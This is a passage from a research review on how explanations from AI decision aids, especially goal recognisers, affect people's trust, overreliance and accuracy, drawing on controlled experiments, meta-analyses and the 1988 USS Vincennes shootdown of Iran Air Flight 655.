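Neither experiment involved anyone who monitors ships for a living, which is normal in the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. About a third of the studies simulated an AI system rather than building a working one.

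By recruiting online, Alshehri and colleagues got 280 participants, probably more than they could have found among coastguard officers. They assigned these people to conditions at random, so they can be fairly confident that the explanations caused the differences between the groups. If an explanation confuses most attentive online participants, that is a good reason to redesign it before showing it to professionals. The results may also apply quite well to new recruits, or to agency workers on their first night shift in a care home.

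The findings carry over less well to experienced staff, because experience affects how much people rely on AI advice. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) summarises earlier research in which novices relied heavily on AI advice, while experts tended to dismiss it even when this made their decisions worse. An experienced officer might therefore have ignored the unexplained recogniser that misled the online participants, and would have had less need of an explanation. But the explanations mainly helped people accept correct advice, which experts are said to be bad at, so they might also help an officer more than a novice. The experiment cannot show which prediction is right.

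An officer would also know things the participants didn't, such as which boats fish which grounds in which season, or where the signal always drops out. Because the study left out such knowledge, it may have underestimated what explanations can do. The rover experiment has the same limitation, as there were no real users to recruit. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that their crowd workers may not have been engaged enough, and have begun sessions in which a few highly engaged people think aloud as they use the explanations.

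The experiments also lack time pressure. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), which concerns systems that process language, argues that experts with unlimited time will probably do as well alone as with an AI system, so researchers should test whether the system helps them when time is short. Explanations took extra time in the ship experiment, so people under time pressure might not read them. Participants in the tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* also took longer with AI assistance, and busy teachers might skip the explanations and just follow the system.

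The still images also removed the option to wait, which matters in a control room. Participants had to decide from one picture. A real officer could watch the vessel for another ten minutes, call it on the radio, or ask a patrol plane to look, and might learn more from any of these than from an explanation of what the vessel had done so far. Participants used the recogniser only eight times each, whereas an officer would use it for months and could learn how often it had been right, at least for ships that reached port.

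## Experiments that show evidence for and against each goal

XGR gives people the recogniser's answer and then reasons for it. Tim Miller, one of XGR's designers, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that this is often the wrong kind of help. He proposes evaluative AI instead, which gives people evidence for and against each option and leaves the judgement to them.

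### Miller's case against recommending first

Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet most decision support works like Bluster, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

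Miller's first objection is that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, which they then accept or dismiss without weighing the others. Adding reasons doesn't solve this, because the reasons support the same option. Even an answer to "why not the park?" gives only the case against the park and leaves out any evidence that the car might be going there. His second objection is that recommendations give experts too little control. Experts usually start with a hunch and want to test it, but a recommending system explains its own choice instead.

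He cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by J. W. Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people contrary evidence, but a weaker reason to hide the recommendation, since a trainee could test a machine's recommendation in the same way.

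Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The tool still has a lot of influence, because a busy doctor is unlikely to examine the four diagnoses it ruled out.

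Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. An officer who follows a ship for hours has that time, but a night carer who must decide within a minute whether to go down the corridor may not. Miller also expects people to find evaluative AI harder to use and to like it less, and he concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

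### Fewer mistakes, or just less influence

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test, in which 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A computer model helped them but was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw only that evidence. The third saw only evidence for and against each of the three prices.

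| | Prediction with its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Showing people evidence on all three prices cut overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 7, compared with showing them the prediction. Such a change is not always an improvement. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of a system's answers, right or wrong, and then become more sceptical and accept 60 per cent. Overreliance falls from 80 to 60 per cent and underreliance rises from 20 to 40. If the system is right half the time and there are only two possible answers, people make as many mistakes as before.

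In the house-price experiment, overreliance fell by more than underreliance rose, so people made better decisions overall. Taken literally, Le and colleagues' printed formula for overreliance counts every wrong decision about a house that the model got wrong, as the formula in the ship experiments does. The average of overreliance and underreliance is then the overall error rate, which was 46 per cent with the prediction and 39 per cent with evidence on all three prices.

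Hiding the prediction was not enough to produce this benefit. People who saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction made mistakes about 48 per cent of the time. Many could not tell which price the evidence supported, so they relied on what they already knew about houses.

Two-sided evidence also failed badly in one case. A house had sold for a high price, but the model's evidence favoured a medium one. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium. The evidence came from the same model as the prediction, so it contained the same mistake. A goal recogniser with an outdated map would have the same problem.

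### Three ways to present the same recogniser

Alshehri and colleagues brought evaluative AI to goal recognition in their 2025 experiment. They gave 275 people six scenarios from the ship-monitoring task and assigned them at random to three conditions:

- Answer with probabilities (89 people). Participants saw the probability of each goal and XGR's explanation.
- Answer alone (96). They saw the predicted goal and XGR's explanation, but no probabilities.
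- Two-sided evidence (90). They saw the strongest observations for and against each goal, but no prediction.

All three groups used the same recogniser, which was wrong half the time. Every participant had both the recogniser and explanations, so the experiment can show which presentation was best but not whether any of them was better than a plain map.

On the destination question, two-sided evidence reduced overreliance and increased underreliance compared with both other presentations. People in this group were not shown the recogniser's answer, so their two scores are error rates. They made fewer mistakes where the recogniser was wrong and more where it was right. This could happen if hiding the answer made the recogniser less influential, even if nobody became better at spotting its mistakes. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge destinations for themselves and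 made less use of the evidence.

The table shows where two-sided evidence led to significantly better or worse Brier scores than the other presentations, according to the published tests. A dash means no significant difference.

| Scenario | Destination: vs answer with probabilities | Destination: vs answer alone | Coastguard: vs answer with probabilities | Coastguard: vs answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
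| 1 (simple) | – | Worse | – | – |
| 2 (simple) | – | Worse | Better | Better |
| 3 (complex) | – | Worse | – | Worse |
| 4 (complex) | – | Better | Better | – |
| 5 (complex) | – | Better | – | – |
| 6 (complex) | Better | Better | – | Worse |

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that two-sided evidence tends to work best for destinations in complex scenarios, and they treat scenario 3 as an exception that participants found easier than expected. But the recogniser's accuracy could explain the pattern just as well. The answer alone did better in three scenarios and two-sided evidence did better in the other three. The recogniser was wrong half the time. If it was right about the destination in the three scenarios where the answer alone did better and wrong in the other three, people who saw its answer would have done well in the first group and badly in the second by following it. The comparison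 by scenario doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can't rule this out.

The advantage over the answer with probabilities is also slight, appearing in only one scenario for destinations, with a p-value of 0.03. Judging by the test statistics printed beside them, the p-values come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. Researchers normally use a two-sided test when either version might be better, and that would double the p-value to just over 0.05.

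The results for sending the coastguard were mixed. Two-sided evidence did better than both alternatives in scenario 2 but worse than the answer alone in scenarios 3 and 6. The researchers write that the answer alone appeared to reduce overreliance but that the groups did not differ significantly, although they report a p-value of 0.02. They call the difference in underreliance "marginally significant" at p = 0.11, which is not significant by the usual standard. The task set a threshold for intervention, typically a 50 per cent chance of illegal fishing, so disagreement about when to act is a less likely cause of the mixed results than in the earlier ship experiment.

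People with two-sided evidence finished quickly, although Miller expected it to require extra effort. Those who saw only the answer took about the same time, and those who saw the answer with probabilities took about 15 per cent longer. In the house-price experiment, time did not differ between the groups. Alshehri and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the evidence to confirm what they already thought, without evaluating every option. If so, the speed is a bad sign, because Miller's approach depends on people testing their own first idea.

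### Critiques of a visible prediction

A system can also show its recommendation together with the evidence against it. In the rover experiment by da Silva Ferreira and colleagues, the Critique explanations do this by pointing out observed actions that don't fit the predicted missions. These explanations raised people's ratings of the correct missions when the recogniser was right, but not when it was wrong.

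The rise is weaker evidence for critiques than it looks, because it compares the same people before and after they read one. The average rose by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale after critiques, and by 0.41 among people who instead read an Impact explanation, which only names the most influential actions. Only the increase after critiques was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that critiques worked better. For a correct prediction, the two explanations were also nearly identical, except that the Critique added one sentence saying that all the observed actions contributed to the predicted missions.

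When the recogniser was wrong, critiques barely lowered the average rating of the wrong missions, from 3.86 to 3.80. The recogniser had predicted only two of these four missions, so the average could hide a modest drop for those two. But participants' rankings of the missions also stayed about as close to the recogniser's as before (0.65 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical). People seem to have followed the prediction even after reading that it didn't fit the evidence.

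Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues suggest that their critiques may not have been critical enough. The order may also have mattered, because participants had already seen the prediction and rated the missions before the Critique appeared, and the Critique began by repeating the prediction. Based on Miller's argument about fixation, we would expect little change in those conditions. Researchers could test this by showing some participants the mismatched actions before the prediction.

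### Arguments for and against a language model's answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested two-sided arguments on people who mostly could not check the answer themselves. Their position resembles that of an operator who can't see an agent's true goal. High-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, judged a language model's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

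| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasons why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |

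"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. One can use it to work out a different measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. People who saw no explanation accepted 57.3 per cent of all answers, and 47.3 per cent of those were wrong, so they accepted about 27 wrong answers in every 100 shown. Since 50 of the 100 were wrong, they accepted about 54 per cent of the wrong ones.

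Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that reasoning texts and one-sided justifications are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that the one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in their results false trust was highest with no explanation. They acknowledge this result in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

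The model's full reasoning was informative by ordinary standards. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, left acceptance of wrong ones at 54 per cent, and tied with two-sided arguments for the most correct judgements. The warning fits one-sided justifications better, because they slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers compared with reading nothing, although they raised acceptance of right answers much more.

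Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with arguments on both sides, 7 points lower than with no explanation. But each condition included only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so this difference is about the size of its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, and the ranking of the five conditions could well change in a larger study.

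The researchers asked a language model to argue against every answer, including the right ones, so its arguments were not always evidence. Their published example is a correct solution to a calculus problem, and much of the case against it consists of mistakes that someone could make while solving the problem. An evaluative recogniser's evidence against a goal is better because it comes from what the agent did.

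Two-sided arguments may make judgements less accurate when the reader already knows the answer. Among participants who said they knew it at once, 61.5 per cent of judgements were correct with arguments on both sides, compared with 80 per cent when they saw only the model's answer. These subgroups are probably small. Among people who thought they could solve the problem given time, 64 per cent of judgements were correct with both sides and 47 per cent with the answer only. An experienced carer who knows why a resident is up may therefore need two-sided evidence less than a colleague who has a few ideas but no firm view.

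### How much evidence people require

Two people can be equally good at telling illegal fishing from innocent sailing and still make different mistakes, because one of them needs less evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates ability from caution by using the hit rate H (the share of illegal vessels that a person stops) and the false alarm rate F (the share of innocent vessels that the person stops):

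sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. An officer who stops 84 per cent of illegal vessels and 16 per cent of innocent ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 0. A second officer, who stops more of both, 93 and 31 per cent respectively, has the same sensitivity but a threshold of −0.5.

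Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare recommendations with evaluative AI. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from AI output that was right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five conditions, but evaluative AI was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

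Participants who saw a recommendation required less evidence than those with no AI. Their threshold was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an added explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and the chance to explore alternatives. Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold that was not significantly different from that of participants with no AI. This supports Miller's view that the recommendation itself affects how people weigh evidence.

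A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated threshold of about 1.16, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that helps depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. The more serious concern is that a recommendation can change an officer's threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

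Benk and Miller also write that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were lay people who differed in how much they knew about the task, so it is still unknown whether professional analysts would resist the shift.

### Liking, trust and correct judgement

Two-sided evidence didn't make people trust the recogniser more in the 2025 ship experiment. Ratings of confidence, reliability and safety did not differ significantly between the three presentations, and people found the system less predictable when it showed two-sided evidence. This doesn't necessarily count against the approach, because people had little reason to put more trust in a recogniser that was wrong half the time. Alshehri and colleagues write that participants' "behavioral trust", as reflected in their accuracy, was significantly better. But accuracy measures how well people decided, and people can decide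 better while trusting the system less.

Participants also tended to rate the answer with its explanation alone as more satisfying (p = 0.05), more detailed (p = 0.03) and more complete (p = 0.06) than two-sided evidence. The evidence for this preference is weak, because the tests across all three groups did not reach significance. Still, it does not support the near-unanimous preference for Prudence in Miller's audience. People who like the idea of balanced advice may like it less when they have to use it.

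In the rover experiment, participants' opinions depended on whether they saw both kinds of explanation. When the prediction was wrong, those who saw both gave the Critique 5.19 out of 7 for helping them judge when to trust the AI, and the Impact explanation 4.54. Among those who saw only one kind, the scores were 4.67 and 4.40, which is not a significant difference. Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues note that people generally prefer longer explanations, and the critiques of wrong predictions were much longer.

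In the exam experiment, the explanation that participants most often found helpful did not lead to the best judgements. Participants found the one-sided justification helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. The figure was 72 per cent for arguments on both sides and 57 per cent for the model's full reasoning, but these two tied for the most correct judgements. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 67 per cent correctly.

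People who trust a system more may also check it less. In an experiment on fact-checking with an AI system, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice (a correlation of 0.43) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (−0.29). One participant who distrusted the system wrote that they "had to check what it claimed". The correlations don't establish whether the trust or the behaviour came first, but they suggest a risk for evaluative AI. People who came to trust a recogniser might stop reading the evidence against the goal they favoured.

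## Pooled results from other kinds of decision aid

Only a few experiments test explained goal recognition, and their results are mixed. Many more test explanations from other AI systems, such as systems that help people classify images or spot fake reviews. Several researchers have averaged the results of these experiments in meta-analyses.

### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the results section, and weak is the usual description for a correlation of this size.

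About 78 per cent of the variation in the correlation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Judging by Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread, the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. They don't report separate figures for different fields, so their work can't show whether explanations matter more for trust in healthcare than elsewhere.

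A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since someone who likes a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy. Recent experiments that vary the explanation are better evidence that explanations affect trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers' average trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with limited explanations or none.

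*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised people's trust and their sense of understanding the system, and a statistical analysis linked the two increases. Alshehri and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their Sokoban experiment without such an analysis. But participants rated their own understanding, and people can feel they understand a system when they don't.

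None of these results shows whether the extra trust was deserved, and researchers seldom measure how people act on it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and only two that measured reliance.

### Explanations and performance

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI systems performed separately and together. Differences are given in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

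Explanations made no significant difference to that shortfall, which was 0.25 with them and 0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to emphasize explanations less. However, their comparison mixes results from very different tasks, which could hide a small effect.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared people who saw an AI system's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. The average person with an explanation would therefore do better than about 54 per cent of people without one, rather than the 50 per cent expected if explanations had no effect.

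The benefit was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated this risk by checking each study for problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting.

| Studies included | Added effect of explanations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations had an effect close to zero (−0.02), but they change the system's input rather than the agent's goal, so this result doesn't contradict the apparent benefit of XGR's counterfactuals in the ship experiment.

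That benefit is very large by comparison, though. With 69 people in each group, a p-value below 0.001 implies that the fullest explanation improved judgements of the ship's destination by more than half a standard deviation, about six times Haag's average. Explanations may have helped more in that task because the unexplained recogniser had made people's judgements worse. Even so, another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. The explanations had no effect on decisions about sending the coastguard, which is closer to what we would expect from the pooled studies.

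Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the person or the AI system was better at the task alone mattered much more. The two together did better than either alone when the person was better, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on the system.

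If this applies to goal recognition, a carer who has known the residents for years might do better with a recogniser than either would alone. An agency worker would probably improve too, but might still do worse than the recogniser alone.

### Learning from outcomes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results. They found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told whether an answer had been right.

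With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, but the uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern fits the idea that people have to learn which explanations to believe, but the evidence is weak because no study assigned feedback at random and only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

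Staff who use a goal recogniser often get such feedback late or not at all. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback, so even a coastguard officer may not learn much from a ship's arrival two days later. Training could provide some of the missing feedback. Staff could practise on recordings of residents whom nobody interrupted, read the recogniser's explanation, and then see where each resident went.

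### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In many early experiments, the AI system was much more accurate than the participants, so an explanation could raise their scores just by making them follow the system more often. Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) by using systems about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and their final decisions were no more accurate than when they were shown the answer alone.

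Explanations written by people had the same effect. This matters for XGR because its designers modelled its explanations on those people give. If readers take the presence of a good reason as a sign of competence, a more natural explanation could make a wrong inference more convincing.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) also found that reliance changed without any gain in accuracy. People overrode fewer wrong recommendations when the system also showed predicted outcomes, but accuracy stayed between 65.5 and 66.9 per cent in all three conditions. The researchers attribute this to two effects that cancelled each other out.

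### The cost of checking

People may also accept a wrong answer because checking it takes too much effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this explanation with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to work out which of four exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the system's suggested route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

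On the largest mazes, grids of 50 by 50 squares, the highlighted route reduced overreliance because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. It had no such effect on small and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were no better than the suggestion alone. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

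A simple formula captures the trade-off between effort and reward that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe:

value of checking = chance the system is wrong × chance the check reveals it × gain from correcting it

In the experiment where higher pay reduced overreliance, the bonus for a correct answer was either 50 cents or 1 cent. If the system were wrong one time in five and a check always revealed the error, a check would be worth 10 cents of effort at the higher bonus but only a fifth of a cent at the lower one.

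Higher stakes don't guarantee that people will get more out of an explanation. Correcting an error in a care home or a coastguard control room can bring enormous benefits, but a check that can't reveal the error has no value.

### Verifying an inferred goal

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The maze is an exception, since anyone who sees the route cross a wall knows the system is wrong.

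A user can only partly verify an explanation of an inferred goal. Suppose a recogniser infers that a resident is heading for the front door. Its explanation is that she walked past the bathroom, and would have gone in if she had wanted to use it. A carer can check that she walked past and that the bathroom was open, but neither check confirms that she is going to the front door.

If the list of goals were complete and the resident's actions ruled out all but one, the carer could verify that goal by elimination. This is the best argument for including counterfactual actions, because they let the carer test whether an action rules a goal out. But elimination fails if the resident's true goal is missing from the list, or if she has forgotten where the bathroom is.

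Users can usually verify the goal only when it is too late for the explanation to help them decide whether to intervene. For example, a ship's destination is certain once it docks, and a resident's once she is out of the door.

Staff can often catch errors in the observations in time, and a recogniser could help by attaching the camera clip or sensor record to each action it cites. Other AI systems often leave out such evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined about 369,000 chatbot answers in saved conversations. Almost 32 per cent invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a written web address that the user could follow.

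Explanations might also do more than help people check a particular answer. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, some experts received an explanation of an AI system's overall logic before they started making predictions. They became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate tasks to the system more often and more effectively. For a recogniser, the equivalent would be teaching staff during training which goals are on its list and what its sensors can't detect. This would prepare a carer for goals missing from the list better than any explanation of a single alert.

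### Identifying a software agent's goal

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden goals by studying software agents whose goals they have set themselves. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Each agent had one of four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and then the ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation of the agent's decisions, and asked them to pick the agent's goal, which random guessing would get right 25 per cent of the time.

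| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expected | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The expected rewards helped mainly with one goal. Only the agent trying to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. On the other three goals, people did little better than guessing. The highlighted images were misleading, as people's most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

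Participants were generally overconfident. Their more confident answers were more often right with the video but more often wrong with the description of the next action. For all four kinds of explanation, people's ratings of how well they understood the explanation and how easily they could identify the goal did not correlate with their accuracy.

The warning about confidence should also apply to goal recognition, since participants were inferring a goal from a short list, as users of a recogniser do. Asking control room officers whether the explanations were clear would reveal little about whether they had identified the right port.

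The ranking of the explanations is harder to apply to goal recognition because they describe the agent's inner workings, and a coastguard has no chart of the rewards a smuggler expects. Towers and colleagues also gave participants no predicted goal to accept or reject. The video's success does suggest that a recogniser could try showing what the same resident did on earlier nights when she put on her shoes. That would work only if the home had recorded those nights and let her reach her destination.

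### Full, contrastive and no explanation

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared longer and shorter explanations from agents programmed with explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an agent's goal is to get coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, use the machine in the office of a colleague, Ann, or buy coffee at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen.

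A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six facts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

A contrastive answer explains why the agent did one thing instead of another. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives only two of the six facts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

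In an experiment, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers to full ones, and that contrastive answers increased their trust, sense of understanding and confidence that the system was correct. To his surprise, giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

This supports XGR's practice of citing one or two actions and answering "why not?" about a specific goal. It also suggests that adding every relevant fact for transparency could make an explanation worse. But trust and a feeling of understanding are not evidence of better decisions. Winikoff's agents also differ from a recogniser. When an agent's explanation cites a preference for its own card, its program actually used that preference, whereas a recogniser's report that a resident prefers the front door would be a guess.

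## Accident reports and crew tests in military settings

Winikoff's software agents can report their own goals, but a warship's crew has to infer the goal of an approaching pilot. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misjudged a pilot's goal and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew, not software, drew the inference. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, but it could not identify an aircraft's type, let alone its pilot's intentions. The case therefore does not show how accurate automated recognisers are, but it is useful because investigators could compare Aegis's recordings of what the sensors detected with what the crew believed.

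### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crews were under standing orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The ship's identification supervisor checked a list of commercial flights, but Flight 655, due to leave at 9.50, did not take off until 10.17. On each of the two previous mornings, F-14 fighters from the same airport had been on patrol from 10.30. The take-off time therefore did little to show whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter.

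The supervisor then reported a signal in Mode II, a military transponder mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the supervisor had attributed the signal to the wrong aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his console, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment stayed set to receive signals from the area around the airport. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent the signal, and the weather that day let radio waves travel unusually far. Another crew member labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screens.

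One officer jumped up and told the captain, William Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship broadcast repeated warnings and got no reply. In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who passed aircraft data to the senior officers, reported that the aircraft was descending.

The table compares the crew's main beliefs with what Fogarty found.

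| What the crew believed | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sent a military code linked to F-14s | Aegis recorded only a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use |
| It was descending | It climbed throughout and was above 12,000 feet when Rogers turned the firing key |
| It was speeding up, to 445 knots by one account | It sped up gradually to about 385 knots; an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 |
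| It was not flying like an airliner, because it was off the centre of its airway | It was about 3 nautical miles off centre in an airway 20 miles wide |
| It ignored radio warnings | It did not reply, but its pilots were probably not monitoring the civil distress frequency |
| It was heading for the ship | It was, but the ship was only a mile from the centre of the airway |

A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight. The ship's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because it was sending out no radar signals and partly because he knew about the F-14's ability to attack ships. So an officer could hear that the aircraft was an F-14 and still doubt that it was attacking. But the captain also relied on the fact that the aircraft would not pass close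 to his own ship, and Rogers could not assume this about his.

### Whether an explanation could have helped

Rogers gave investigators 16 considerations behind his decision. Several concerned the general situation, such as the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas and an intelligence warning about the 4 July weekend. Some overlapped, such as the weekend warning and a prediction of Iranian retaliation for recent defeats, which covered much the same period. Another consideration, the F-14's ability to attack ships, mattered only if the aircraft was an F-14. By Good's rule for combining evidence, such a list is weaker than its length suggests.

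Rogers did consider evidence that the aircraft might not be hostile. He had permission to fire when it was 20 miles away, but he waited because his ship had detected no radar signals from it.

A recogniser using the Aegis data could have listed the evidence against an attack: the aircraft was climbing, was inside a civil airway and was sending no Mode II code. This would have contradicted the false reports in time for someone to check them. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system's data. However, a recogniser connected to the identification supervisor's equipment would have cited the Mode II signal as evidence of an F-14, giving a faithful explanation that repeated the supervisor's mistake.

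Rogers's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on a small readout in front of him but didn't check it before passing on the report of a descent. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had worked with and considered reliable. He might also not have read a panel showing a system's reasons for inferring an aircraft's goal.

The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers relied on could not display altitude. Fogarty recommended adding it, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. In the final minute, an upward arrow would probably have helped more than an explanation, because the crew most urgently needed to correct a false observation.

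Even correct observations would not have proved that the aircraft was harmless. Crowe pointed out that an attacker could send a civilian code or fly along an airway, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. But a steady climb along a civil airway is normally much more typical of an airliner than of an attacker.

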